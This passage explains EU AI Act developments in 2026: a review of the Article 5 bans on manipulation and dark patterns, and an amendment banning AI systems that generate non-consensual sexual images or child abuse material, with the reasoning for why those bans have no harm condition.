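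That report, from May 2026, is the first official review of the banned practices. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list yet. The European Commission thinks the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people already cover the most harmful dark patterns (interfaces designed to mislead or pressure users) and addictive designs. It will still monitor such designs, along with AI companions and mental health chatbots. It also wants to see how authorities interpret "significant" financial harm in fraud cases.

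An amendment in July 2026 left the ban on manipulation unchanged but added two new bans to Article 5. They cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The review had concluded that the ban on manipulation did not cover such systems, because they don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the 2025 guidelines don't cover them.

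Neither of the new bans has a harm condition. Legislators could leave it out because they could define the forbidden material by what it shows and, for images of adults, by whether the person consented. A manipulative reply is harder to define this way, since the same sentence can fairly warn one user and mislead another.
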